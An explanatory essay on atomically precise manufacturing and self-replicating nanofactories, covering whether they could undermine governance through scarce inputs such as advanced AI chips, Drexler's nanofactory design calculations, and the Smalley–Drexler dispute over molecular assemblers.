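# Atomically precise manufacturing, self-replicating factories and control through scarce materials

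## Why would a machine that can make almost anything undermine control through scarce materials?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology for building large products from molecular parts, with every atom in a specified place. The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in the 1980s. In its mature form, a desktop factory could turn simple chemicals into computers, machinery, solar cells or more factories like itself. Nobody has built such a factory, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible.

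Governments might stop some dangerous projects by denying them a physical input that they need and that few suppliers can provide. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, for example, and a leading AI system needs many thousands of advanced chips. Such an input is a material chokepoint, and whoever controls it can stop the project without governing the people who run it. An APM machine that made these inputs from air and hydrocarbons would seem to end this form of control.

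### Restraint without a world state

In this debate, restraint means an agreed or enforced halt on certain projects or technologies across the whole civilisation. The most demanding case for it comes from the long reflection, a proposed long period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what to do with the future. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are its best-known advocates. Ord's plan, quoted in *What is existential security?*, has three phases. Humanity first lowers the risk of its own ruin and keeps it low, then reflects, and only then tries to achieve its potential. Suggested lengths for the middle phase range from centuries to a million years, according to *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry by members of the effective altruism movement.

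A halt would have to be very reliable to last that long. If it has the same chance *p* of failing every year, and one failure is final, it survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. A halt that could recover from a breach would be more likely to last.

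In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that competition creates the need for an enforcer. On Assadi's account, farming spread because farmers could feed more people on the same land and so won their fights with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed and nobody chose this outcome. A group that ignores a halt might gain a similar edge over groups that observe it. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that each community can disregard what its rivals do.

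A world government is the most obvious of these, but many people who want restraint do not want one. It might come about by conquest. If it turned tyrannical, no outside power would remain to oppose it. Creating it might also pre-empt the reflection it was supposed to protect. Critics cited in *Long reflection* object that nearly eliminating existential risk would require making the large, irreversible decisions, including those about global governance, that the reflection was meant to consider.

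Controlling scarce inputs seems to avoid the difficulty. The few states that host the suppliers would agree on what to sell and to whom. Other countries would keep their armies and parliaments, and inspectors would watch a few plants and shipments instead of every laboratory.

### Chips as a present chokepoint

Advanced chips are the clearest current example. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make them a good point of control. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill data centres and draw a lot of power. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects. Regulators can count them. A handful of firms dominate several steps in making them. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because people can easily copy and share them.

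One of those steps depends on a single company, the Dutch firm ASML, which is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest layers of a chip with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength. ASML says in *EUV lithography systems* that developing them took more than €6 billion and 17 years. It has never shipped one to China, as Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). China is trying to make its own. A Chinese startup unveiled a prototype EUV light source in 2026, but the experts Jo consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that the country can develop a viable machine within a decade. Even in older kinds of lithography, China makes about five machines a year against ASML's 130, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*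 (2026).

So this chokepoint holds for now, but it is more likely to last decades than the centuries a long reflection would need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that other countries could eventually produce their own chips, which would remove the opportunity for control, and that better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. The suppliers' governments also have to keep agreeing with each other. A bill before the US Congress would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools, after which Washington would apply its own controls to their equipment; the Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports.

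Control through a chokepoint still raises the worry about concentrated power. Sastry and colleagues count centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through chips, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* extends the concern to many forms of international restraint on AI. But a supplier has less power than a world state, because it can refuse a shipment but cannot tax or imprison the customer.

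*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something harmless, they can be confident that nobody is developing dangerous AI in secret. This reasoning depends on a nearly complete count of chips. A general manufacturing machine that could make good chips from ordinary chemicals would undermine that count by producing chips that no register listed.

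### Precision, generality and self-replication

Writers on APM often treat three largely unrelated properties as one: placing atoms exactly, making many kinds of product, and making copies of the machine itself.

Some techniques already achieve atomic precision. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials on a metal surface with 35 xenon atoms, moving them one at a time with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. In DNA origami, strands of DNA in solution fold themselves into a shape a designer has chosen. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the risks of atomically precise manufacturing (APM), counts neither technique as APM because neither can be programmed to make objects large enough to see and handle.

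General-purpose manufacturing already exists in a coarse form. A good machine shop can make parts for pumps, engines, rifles and other machine tools, to tolerances of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or tens of thousands of atoms. The shop is a modest example of a general-purpose fabricator, meaning any machine or set of machines that can make a very wide range of products from a few inputs, whether or not it is atomically precise. It cannot build a second machine shop on its own, because it needs people to operate it and to buy in the motors, electronics and steel.

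A system can replicate itself without having either of the other properties. In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described a toy made of plywood shapes that stay separate when someone shakes them in a tray. If two pieces already hooked together are added and the tray is shaken again, the loose pieces hook together into copies of that pair. They can make nothing else. A bacterium combines replication with molecular precision and can divide in about twenty minutes under good conditions, but it mostly makes more bacteria.

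Drexler's proposal combines all three. It relies on mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules at a chosen site. A nanofactory would do this on a useful scale, in an enclosed factory where fixed molecular machines make parts and join them into large products. Its feedstock, or raw material, would be something plentiful, such as simple hydrocarbons.

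Each property threatens a chokepoint in a different way. Precision determines which inputs a machine can make, since a machine shop's tolerances are too coarse for leading-edge chips. Generality lets one machine replace many suppliers. Replication lets a single machine grow into an industry. Engineers describe replication with three terms. The seed is the smallest set of machines from which a self-replicating system can grow. Doubling time is how long the system takes to double its productive capacity. Closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that the factory can make.

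Closure matters most for control. A 1,000-tonne factory with 95 per cent closure still needs 50 tonnes of outside parts for every copy, and if those parts are hard to make, their supplier can restrict copying. Doubling time determines how long anyone has to react. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed production systems that could double in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become about 1,000 tonnes after twenty doublings, or 56 hours, if feedstock, power and cooling kept pace.

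### Where the idea came from

The theory of self-replication predates the idea of building with atoms. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. His design had a constructor that builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the two in order. When given a description of itself, the machine builds a second machine, copies the description, and puts the copy inside the new machine. The same constructor can build other things from other descriptions, so replication is one use of a more general ability. However, the machine assembled itself from ready-made parts, and the design did not specify who would make them.

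In a 1959 lecture at the California Institute of Technology, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined remotely operated hands that would build ten sets of hands at a quarter of the size, which would build smaller ones in turn, until a billion tiny lathes were working at once. These little factories would not copy themselves. At one four-thousandth of full size, a billion lathes would contain less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman also saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent people from arranging atoms one by one.

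Drexler brought the two lines together. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he pointed to living cells as evidence that molecular machinery works, and argued that engineers who learned to design proteins could build first-generation molecular machines and use them to build better ones. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the idea to the general public. It centered on the molecular assembler, a programmable nanoscale device that builds structures by mechanosynthesis. Drexler wrote that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers.

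Some readers of *Engines of Creation* overlooked the "almost" and were alarmed by a claim Drexler does not defend. In the book, Drexler acknowledged that the technology could not build everything that could exist, and he later told Open Philanthropy that APM does not include a "universal assembler" capable of making any possible object. But a machine that fell well short of universal could still make most of what an arms inspector worries about.

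### The argument, step by step

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known statement of the danger in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy noted that building nuclear weapons had, for a time, required both protected information and raw materials so rare that they were effectively unavailable. The dangers from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, Joy wrote, "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials", because knowledge would be enough. Joy treated self-replication separately, as something that amplifies the harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated a related fear more generally in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

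Applied to chokepoints, the argument runs as follows:

1. The machine can make nearly any product, including the inputs that now serve as chokepoints.
2. It works from common feedstock, such as air, rock, seawater or simple hydrocarbons.
3. It can copy itself.
4. Small actors, meaning groups with far fewer resources than a major state, such as a company, a sect or a small country, can get the machine and hide it.
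5. Therefore denying inputs no longer stops anyone.

Any of the four premises can fail while the other three hold, so each needs its own test. The generality premise may fail because of chemistry. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, suggested to Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials. The feedstock premise is incomplete because a machine that rearranges atoms cannot turn one element into another. Self-copying fails if closure is below 100 per cent and the missing parts are hard to get.

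The claim about small actors is the least technical of the four and perhaps the easiest to accept too quickly. Until copies of the first machine spread, the machine is itself a scarce input, perhaps the most valuable chokepoint ever, and its owners could refuse to share it or share only a restricted version. Drexler has suggested designing nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons.

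The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because a project also needs designs, skilled people, energy and time, and a fabricator supplies none of these directly. But defeating a particular control would take a much less capable machine than one that makes nearly everything. To get around controls that depend on EUV lithography, a small actor would need a machine that makes good chips, but the machine would not have to make steel or medicine.

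All four premises assume that such a machine is possible. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on this. Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle at between 20 and 70 per cent, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4 or 5 per cent. These figures are one person's guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* repeats them, warns that the 2040 forecast is unstable, and adds that automated research could bring the date much closer. Even if such a machine is impossible, part of the argument would still hold, because factories of ordinary machines, without atomic precision, might still copy themselves from rock and sunlight and make a wide range of goods.

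## How is a molecular factory supposed to work?

The most detailed design for a nanofactory comes from Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). Drexler used known physics and chemistry to calculate what machines made of precisely placed atoms could do if built. Mechadense's Wiki, an online reference by an advocate of the technology, noted in 2020 that the book was still the only focused study of whether advanced APM is feasible, so later claims about nanofactories rely heavily on it.

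The book's worked example is a desktop machine weighing about one kilogram. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey by two researchers who favour the technology, the machine takes in a solution of small organic molecules and produces a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in about an hour. If it can make every part it contains, it can also make a second factory in about an hour. No single device inside can copy itself. *Engines of Creation* had imagined free-moving assemblers that could, but Drexler had abandoned that idea by 1992, according to *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*, an article by the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field.

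### Choosing a reaction site by position

Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid and wait for them to collide. A dissolved molecule can reach every exposed part of its target, so chemists have to find reagents that react strongly in one place and hardly anywhere else. Losses also build up from step to step. Drexler calculated in a 1995 paper, reprinted in a later edition of his *Engines of Creation*, that 200 successive steps with a 90 per cent yield each would turn a tonne of reagents into less than a milligram of product.

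Mechanosynthesis would replace these random collisions with guided ones. A machine could then alter one of two chemically identical sites and leave the other alone, which a dissolved reagent cannot do. The machine would keep reactive molecules bound while guiding them, rather than pick up bare atoms. Drexler stresses this in a recent essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, and blames the popular image of tiny fingers for much of the later controversy. The chemist Richard Smalley made those fingers central to his attack on the whole idea.

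### From feedstock to workpiece

The factory first has to pick the right molecules out of the feedstock. Its outer wall contains rotors with small pockets, each shaped to fit one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule outside, turns inward and changes shape to release it. Some wrong molecules will get through, so the design puts several rotors in series. If each one cut the share of wrong molecules a thousandfold, five would cut it by a factor of 10¹⁵.

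A loose molecule inside the factory could react with anything, so the machinery has to hold each molecule throughout. *Binding and bonding to butadiyne* (2008) describes a proposal for handling one feedstock, a straight molecule of four carbon and two hydrogen atoms. A carbon nanotube would grip the molecule in the surrounding solution and carry it through the wall. Inside, the machinery would bond chemically to the molecule before the nanotube released it.

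The molecule then supplies material for a tool. Freitas and Merkle describe tool tips that end in radicals, which have an unpaired electron, or carbenes, in which a carbon atom has two bonds instead of its usual four. These groups bond to almost anything they touch and would not last long in a flask of liquid, so the workspace has to be a vacuum or filled with an inert gas.

Suppose the workpiece is a small block of diamond with hydrogen atoms covering its surface. One tool bonds to a chosen hydrogen atom and pulls it away, leaving a reactive carbon atom exposed. Another tool presses a small group of carbon atoms against the exposed atom. If the group bonds more strongly to the block than to the tool, it stays behind when the tool withdraws. Other machinery then has to restore both tools before they can work again.

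Two kinds of machine would perform these steps. In a mill, which makes one kind of part, belts and rollers carry tools past a stream of workpieces, and each station repeats the same reaction at high speed. A manipulator is an arm that can follow different instructions each time. Spent tools travel down a tube inside the arm and fresh ones come up. In Drexler's 1991 description, which Freitas and Merkle quote, such an arm completes about a million operations a second.

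In the *Nanosystems* design, mills do most of the chemistry, making a varied stock of standard blocks up to a micrometre wide, about a hundredth of the width of a hair. Arms then put the blocks together. Most of the variety in the factory's products would come from how the standard blocks are arranged, although some arms would work on smaller units to make unusual ones.

### Thermal motion and misplaced atoms

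Every part of the machine vibrates because it is warm. A stiffer machine vibrates less, and the simplest model treats the tool tip as a weight on a spring. Its position then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of

σ = √(kT/kₛ)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*ₛ is the stiffness in newtons per metre. At 300 K, about room temperature, *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 N/m, σ comes to about 0.02 nanometres.

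Now suppose that the nearest wrong site is 0.25 nanometres away, and that the tip reacts there if it strays more than halfway. Halfway is 0.125 nanometres, or about six standard deviations. The chance that the tip is that far off in that direction is about four in ten billion. Small changes in stiffness have a very large effect:

| Stiffness (N/m) | Spread σ (nm) | Halfway point, in standard deviations | Chance of straying past it |
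|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 4.3 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0.020 | 6.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 0.014 | 8.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Drexler's arms are short and thick for this reason. One design is about 100 nanometres tall and 30 wide. But Freitas and Merkle point out that the chance of a miss depends on the stiffness of the whole loop from the tool tip to the workpiece. The parts of the loop act like springs in series, so the loop is less stiff than its softest part. Drexler estimated that a simple, long, thin hydrogen-removing tool has a sideways stiffness of only about 6 N/m. On an arm of 10 N/m, the pair has a stiffness of 3.75 N/m, and the chance of a miss rises to about one in 12,000. Drexler proposed bracing the base of the tool, which would raise the tool's stiffness to about 65 N/m and reduce the chance of a miss to around five in a billion.

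The error rate a factory can accept depends on what it is making. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's smallest proposed assembler, with about 20 million atoms, could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At one operation per atom, about four copies in five would be flawless. For mature systems, Drexler expected one error in 10¹⁵. A diamond block one micrometre wide contains nearly 200 billion atoms, so at that rate about one block in 6,000 would have a flaw, which the factory would have to find or tolerate. Drexler's 1981 paper put the error rate of DNA copying in some living cells at about one in 10¹¹, which is 10,000 times the rate he expected for mature systems.

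The spring model predicts where the tip is likely to be, but not how it will react. A tip in the right place may fail to react before the arm moves on, or it may form the wrong bond. Nearby atoms also pull on the tip as it approaches, and a strong sideways pull has the same effect as a softer spring. The model assumes that the workpiece keeps its shape, but bare surfaces can rearrange their bonds. Heat, light or radiation can also break down finished machinery.

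*Nanosystems* has a chapter on many of these problems and proposes spare capacity and mills that stop when something goes wrong. Each tool and reaction still needs its own quantum-chemical calculation and, in the end, an experiment. Such experiments have begun. For example, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) made carbon structures on a silicon surface (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*).

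### Why small machines would be fast

If two machines have the same shape and their parts move at the same speed, the smaller one finishes each cycle sooner because its parts travel a shorter distance. A machine half the length can complete twice as many cycles in the same time.

A small arm can place its own weight in material much sooner than a large one moving at the same speed. A solid diamond arm 100 nanometres tall and 30 wide would contain about 12 million atoms, so at a million atoms a second it could place its own weight in 12 seconds. Its tip would move 100 nanometres in a microsecond, which is only ten centimetres a second. If everything were enlarged ten million times, the arm would be a metre tall and the atoms would be pieces about two millimetres across. At the same speed, each operation would take ten seconds, and the arm would need almost four years to place its own weight.

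Much of the gap between this design and laboratory work with scanning probe microscopes comes from size. In the laboratory, a machine large enough to see moves to place a few atoms. Freitas and Merkle argue that an efficient replicator should have parts about the same size as the pieces it handles.

Thermal motion and signal errors limit how small the machinery can be. If an engineer makes every dimension of an arm ten times smaller, its stiffness falls tenfold and the spread in its position caused by thermal motion roughly triples. In some designs, pressure waves carry instructions to pistons, and Freitas and Merkle note that errors in reading these signals rise exponentially as the device shrinks.

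A single small arm is also too slow to make anything large. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculates that one arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram. At that rate, a factory would need about 14 quadrillion arms to make a kilogram of carbon parts in an hour. By the same estimate as before, the arms would together weigh only three or four grams. The rest of the factory would hold them in place, supply them, cool them and put their output together.

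### Joining blocks into larger blocks

Drexler proposes building large objects from molecules by convergent assembly. Small machines make small blocks and pass them to larger machines, which join them and pass them on. In Drexler's example, robots build a car from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have built from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Going from molecules to the car would take ten levels of assembly. The desktop factory in *Nanosystems* also has ten stages.

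Freitas and Merkle work through a simpler version in which each stage joins eight cubes into one cube of twice the width. Thirty stages turn blocks one nanometre wide into an object about a metre wide, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. If handling a nanometre block takes 100 nanoseconds and each stage takes twice as long as the one before, the last stage takes about 100 seconds.

The stages keep pace with each other because four half-size machines, each working twice as fast, feed each larger machine. Together they deliver eight blocks in the time the larger machine needs to join eight. After starting up for several minutes, the factory would deliver a metre-wide object every 100 seconds or so, and it could produce its own volume in about half an hour.

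These figures assume that assembly goes smoothly at every scale. The factory can discard faulty blocks, so no stage has to be perfect. But Freitas and Merkle report a warning from the researcher Tad Hogg that output falls abruptly if machines discard too many blocks. The intake can also become a bottleneck, because a larger factory has less surface relative to its volume. Drexler proposes folding the intake surface, like the lining of the gut.

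Larger factories of this kind also copy themselves more slowly. Freitas and Merkle explain that doubling a factory's width gives it eight times the mass but only four times the output, so it takes twice as long to produce its own mass. By that rule, if a one-kilogram factory copies itself in an hour, a one-tonne version would need ten hours. An owner who wanted to grow capacity quickly would do better to make many small factories than one big one.

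### Output, power and waste heat

Drexler's desktop factory would, in theory, generate more energy than it uses. It would combine hydrogen-rich feedstock with oxygen, a controlled form of burning, and keep the carbon as product. According to Drexler's figures, as reported in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), the reaction releases 17 megajoules per kilogram of product, of which about 15 are available to do work. The mills, rotors and computers would turn 3 of these into heat, leaving a surplus of 12.

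At 3 megajoules per kilogram, a factory making a kilogram an hour would give off about 0.8 kilowatts of waste heat, less than a small electric heater. The surplus is about 3.3 kilowatts, which the factory could deliver as power. If nobody used that power, it would become heat too.

These figures depend on reactions that waste very little energy. Drexler's estimate for simpler reactions, in a system not designed to save energy, is about 100 megajoules per kilogram. At the same output, such a factory would give off about 28 kilowatts of heat, as much as a household boiler, and most of the energy would have to come from outside. Merkle told Freitas that essentially all proposals up to then were wasteful in this way. The low figure is therefore a target for mature technology rather than a good estimate for an early machine.

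A factory that used carbon dioxide from the air as feedstock would need a large power supply. Carbon dioxide is carbon that has already burned, and recovering a kilogram of carbon from it takes at least 33 megajoules.

Heat is also hard to remove from such small machinery. Freitas puts the heat from arms in continuous use at about a kilowatt per cubic centimetre. *Nanosystems* proposes carrying coolant through the factory in branching channels, somewhat like blood vessels. Drexler calculated that tiny electric motors could handle up to a megawatt per cubic millimetre, but Mechadense's Wiki warns that this figure holds only for very small volumes or very short bursts, and that cooling sets a much lower limit for anything large.

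### From many carbon products to any product

Nearly all of the detailed analysis concerns what Drexler calls diamondoid structures, which are stiff solids held together by a three-dimensional network of strong bonds, mostly between carbon atoms. Carbon is suitable because its bonds are strong and point in definite directions, so a half-built part should keep its shape. It was also convenient to study because, as Freitas and Merkle note, chemists already had good mathematical descriptions of the forces in hydrocarbons.

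Drexler estimated that a cubic nanometre could hold any of more than 10¹⁴⁸ different diamondoid structures, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. They would include bearings, gears, pumps, motors, very strong structural materials, and mechanical computers that use sliding rods instead of transistors. Freitas gives an estimate of about 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt for Drexler's computer design. Nobody has built such a computer, but the idea matters for controls over chips because a factory that could make only carbon parts might supply computing power without making silicon chips.

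A factory that can make a huge number of shapes may still be limited to a narrow range of materials. Freitas (2006) goes much further and imagines a household factory that makes "any manner of consumer goods" from acetylene or propane, which contain only carbon and hydrogen. Designers could replace many metal and plastic parts with carbon ones that do the same job, and Mechadense's Wiki describes such substitution as the real aim of the technology. Substitution would not work for food, most medicines, or anything else whose usefulness depends on other elements.

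Adding an element to the feedstock is the easiest part of building with it. The factory also needs a molecule to carry the element and a pocket that selectively binds this molecule. Its tool must hold the atom firmly enough to move it but loosely enough to release it. Designers must then find a reaction for each kind of site where the atom belongs, keep the tool from disturbing neighbouring atoms, and find a way to reload the tool. Some materials may not stay in place during construction. On many metals, for instance, loose atoms move across the surface at room temperature.

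Work on tools has mostly focused on carbon. The online notes *molecular manufacturing* describe a theoretical toolset that Freitas and Merkle published in 2008, 16 years after *Nanosystems*. It includes reaction sequences for making diamond and fullerenes (cages and tubes of carbon), and was meant for the more modest goal of building diamond-like structures in a vacuum with a scanning probe.

Even a device that makes only hydrocarbons needs other elements to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle calculate that each new device in one design needs 30 atoms of silicon and 30 of tin, or of a similar element, for its tool tips, and they call these ingredients vitamins. Nobody could restrict such tiny amounts of common elements.

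The argument against chokepoints depends on a machine that can make nearly any product, and *Nanosystems* does not establish that such a machine is possible. Its calculations make a case for building a large family of carbon products. Every other class of material would need its own chemistry, so success with diamond would not guarantee success with steel, proteins or magnets.

### Starting with proteins and DNA

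The first diamondoid factory is hard to build because making its parts requires stiff, atomically precise machinery, and the best way to make such machinery is with a diamondoid factory. In *Molecular building blocks and development strategies for molecular nanotechnology*, Merkle considers it "quite difficult" to make a diamondoid assembler directly with existing technology and recommends several intermediate stages.

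One alternative begins with softer materials, such as proteins and DNA. Biologists can already make both to order, and these molecules can fold and stick together by themselves. Drexler's 1981 plan started with designed proteins, and the last two chapters of *Nanosystems* return to this route.

In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, a presentation to a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) sketched a possible early machine. It would resemble a 3D printer in a box 50 to 100 nanometres wide. Proteins or DNA would assemble themselves into the box and its sliding parts. Flashes of light in three colours would change the shape of molecules between those parts, moving a tool in small steps. The tool would activate chosen spots on the product, and building blocks would drift in from the surrounding liquid and bond there. Operators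 would then supply another kind of block and repeat the cycle.

This arrangement needs no rotors, inner conveyor belts or vacuum. It also needs much less stiffness, because the building blocks are about a nanometre wide and the tool can stray farther from its target without hitting the wrong site. Drexler calculates that when sites are a nanometre apart, a stiffness of 0.25 N/m, a fortieth of that in the earlier example, is enough to keep placement errors below one in 10¹⁴. The machine would be slower, however. Drexler tentatively estimates that each gram of machinery would produce grams of product a day, whereas the desktop factory would produce its own mass every hour.

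Later generations would use smaller blocks and stiffer materials until they could work with diamond. Researchers have continued to explore combining self-assembly with positional manufacturing, which a Foresight Institute (2023) workshop included on its shortlist of designs. In his essay on AI and nanotechnology, Drexler argues that AI has removed the main obstacle, the difficulty of designing new proteins, but he still expects a long chain of further developments.

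The first machines on this route would do little to weaken control through scarce materials. They would need prepared building blocks and could not make their own proteins or light-sensitive molecules. Whoever supplied these materials could cut the machines off, at least until a later generation could make its own parts from simpler chemicals.

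## Did Smalley show that molecular assemblers are impossible?

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, was the most famous critic of Drexler's proposal. If molecular assemblers are impossible, as he claimed, APM is no threat to control through scarce materials. However, he did not show that they are impossible, because his two best-known arguments would also rule out things that chemists and living cells do every day. But he also raised a harder question, which Drexler never fully answered, about how many useful reactions a machine could perform reliably by positioning molecules.

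### Smalley's earlier views

Smalley at first admired Drexler's work. He later told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. MartinBaldan's *Why did Smalley change his mind?* quotes at length a 1996 talk in which Smalley urged scientists to learn to build "atom by atom" on what he called the dry side, without water or living cells.

By 1997 Smalley had doubts about using robots to do it. In *Re*, a mailing-list post, Bishop (1997) quotes him accepting that a robot assembler "almost certainly will work" at scales above one nanometre. His objection concerned the cubic nanometre around the reaction. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz asked him how to solve the problem. Smalley proposed putting "a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the finger" and said he thought that would work. At that point he was arguing only that a bare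 mechanical finger was not enough.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley took a much stronger position in his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. According to its subtitle, Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

The "fat fingers" argument starts from the fact that atoms in a molecule share electrons, so when a new atom arrives, the bonds around it change and the neighbouring atoms move. In the 1997 interview, Smalley estimated that a reaction might closely involve 20 atoms. Each can move in three directions, which makes 60 separate motions, and he thought a machine would have to control all of them. A stiff tool can move whatever it holds in three directions and rotate it about three axes, so it controls six motions at most. Even if every tool controlled all six, ten tools would have to reach the same site at once. The site is about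 a nanometre across, while the arms in Drexler's design are 30 nanometres wide. Even a sharply tapered tip has to be several atoms thick to stay stiff, so ten of them would not fit.

The "sticky fingers" argument is about the difficulty of releasing atoms. A tool has to bond to an atom to carry it, and the bond remains when the tool reaches the destination. A general-purpose machine would need tools that bond to each kind of atom more strongly than the atom's original site does and less strongly than its destination does. Those sites vary enormously between products.

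Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable, in passages quoted in the mailing-list post *Re* (Finney 2001). If every possible reaction suffered from at least one of them, no assembler could work. But Smalley wrote only that it would "often be impossible" to release an atom in the right spot. This supports the conclusion that many reactions would fail, which is much weaker than the one he drew.

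### Why one finger can be enough

Drexler and seven colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, published a reply later in 2001. Freitas and Merkle expanded it in their 2004 book. They point out that many reactions have only two participants, so a surface can hold one while a single tool moves the other. The remaining atoms need no fingers because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Some of Merkle's proposed reactions use two, three or four tools, but none needs a tool for every atom.

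Lee and Ho, at Cornell University, had already made bonds this way. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope to join carbon monoxide molecules to iron atoms on a silver surface, the physics publisher AIP reported.

Richard Jones, a physicist who doubts that Drexler's programme will succeed, still thinks Smalley's central argument is wrong. In Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (MNT is molecular nanotechnology, an older name for much the same programme), Jones points out that atoms react in an ordinary flask with no fingers to guide them. Chemists picture the energy of a group of atoms as a landscape, where a pass connects the valley of the starting molecules to the valley of the products. The landscape has dozens of dimensions, but the atoms hardly ever leave the easy route over the pass. If a reaction needed outside control of every atom, ordinary chemistry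 would be impossible too. Holding one molecule on a surface and another on a tool removes some of the possible motions, so it should make the route simpler.

Jones also describes an experiment in which researchers used a microscope tip to bring two iodobenzene molecules together and join them into biphenyl. He suspects that Smalley's argument would have ruled this out. However, the researchers worked at 20 K (about −253 °C) and had to pass electrons through the tip, because pushing the molecules together was not enough to make them react.

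The ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in cells, shows that neither of the finger problems is fundamental. It takes amino acids in the order that a genetic message specifies, joins them and releases the finished chain. But the example gives Drexler only limited support. A ribosome repeats one kind of reaction on about 20 standard parts, in water, and the product then folds itself into shape. A machine that builds diamond would need different reactions, and ribosomes don't show that those exist.

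### When does an atom let go?

A simple model shows what it takes to solve the sticky-fingers problem. If an atom can move freely between the tool and the product, the chance that it stays on the tool is roughly

exp(−Δ*E*/*kT*)

where Δ*E* is how much more strongly the atom binds to the product than to the tool. At room temperature, *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts. A difference of 0.48 electronvolts would leave the atom on the tool about once in 100 million attempts, the error rate that Drexler's smallest assembler could tolerate. A difference of 0.89 would reduce this to about once in 10¹⁵, the rate he expected of mature systems. For comparison, breaking a typical single bond between carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts.

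So a tool can be sticky and still work, as long as the product is stickier. The model leaves out the possibility that the atom gets stuck on the way because breaking its old bond takes too much energy. Designers have to make tools that avoid this problem. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes a reaction that Merkle and a colleague studied, in which a tool carrying a reactive carbon atom approaches a pair of atoms on a diamond surface. The carbon bonds to the pair without crossing an energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one of its two bonds to the carbon atom, and pulls away to break the other.

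In 2003 this had only been calculated. In 2026 Cowie and colleagues used mechanosynthesis to build carbon structures on silicon. This bears on the sticky-fingers objection because the method works only if the carbon stays behind when the machinery withdraws.

### Had Drexler proposed fingers?

Smalley did not reply to the 2001 rebuttal, and on 16 April 2003 Drexler sent him an open letter accusing him of attacking a straw man. Drexler wrote that he had always proposed to work by "mechanically positioning reactive molecules, not by manipulating individual atoms". He added that no proposal contained what he called "Smalley fingers", because they would solve no problem.

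This is mostly fair. Drexler had described tools that position molecules since 1981, and nobody had proposed a robot with a separate finger for each neighbouring atom. But his popular writing made the misunderstanding easy. In a passage of *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle reprint, the assembler's arm works "Atom by atom (or group by group)". The same passage explains that chemical reactions bond the pieces on contact, so a careful reader could see that assembly did not depend on the arm alone.

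Smalley promised an answer within weeks. When none had come by July, Drexler wrote a second letter, *Toward closure* (Drexler, 2003), which sets out three of Smalley's public statements. In 1999 Smalley looked forward to building things "one atom at a time", but in 2001 he said that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". In March 2003 he again praised building one atom at a time. Drexler suggested that Smalley had abandoned his 2001 position.

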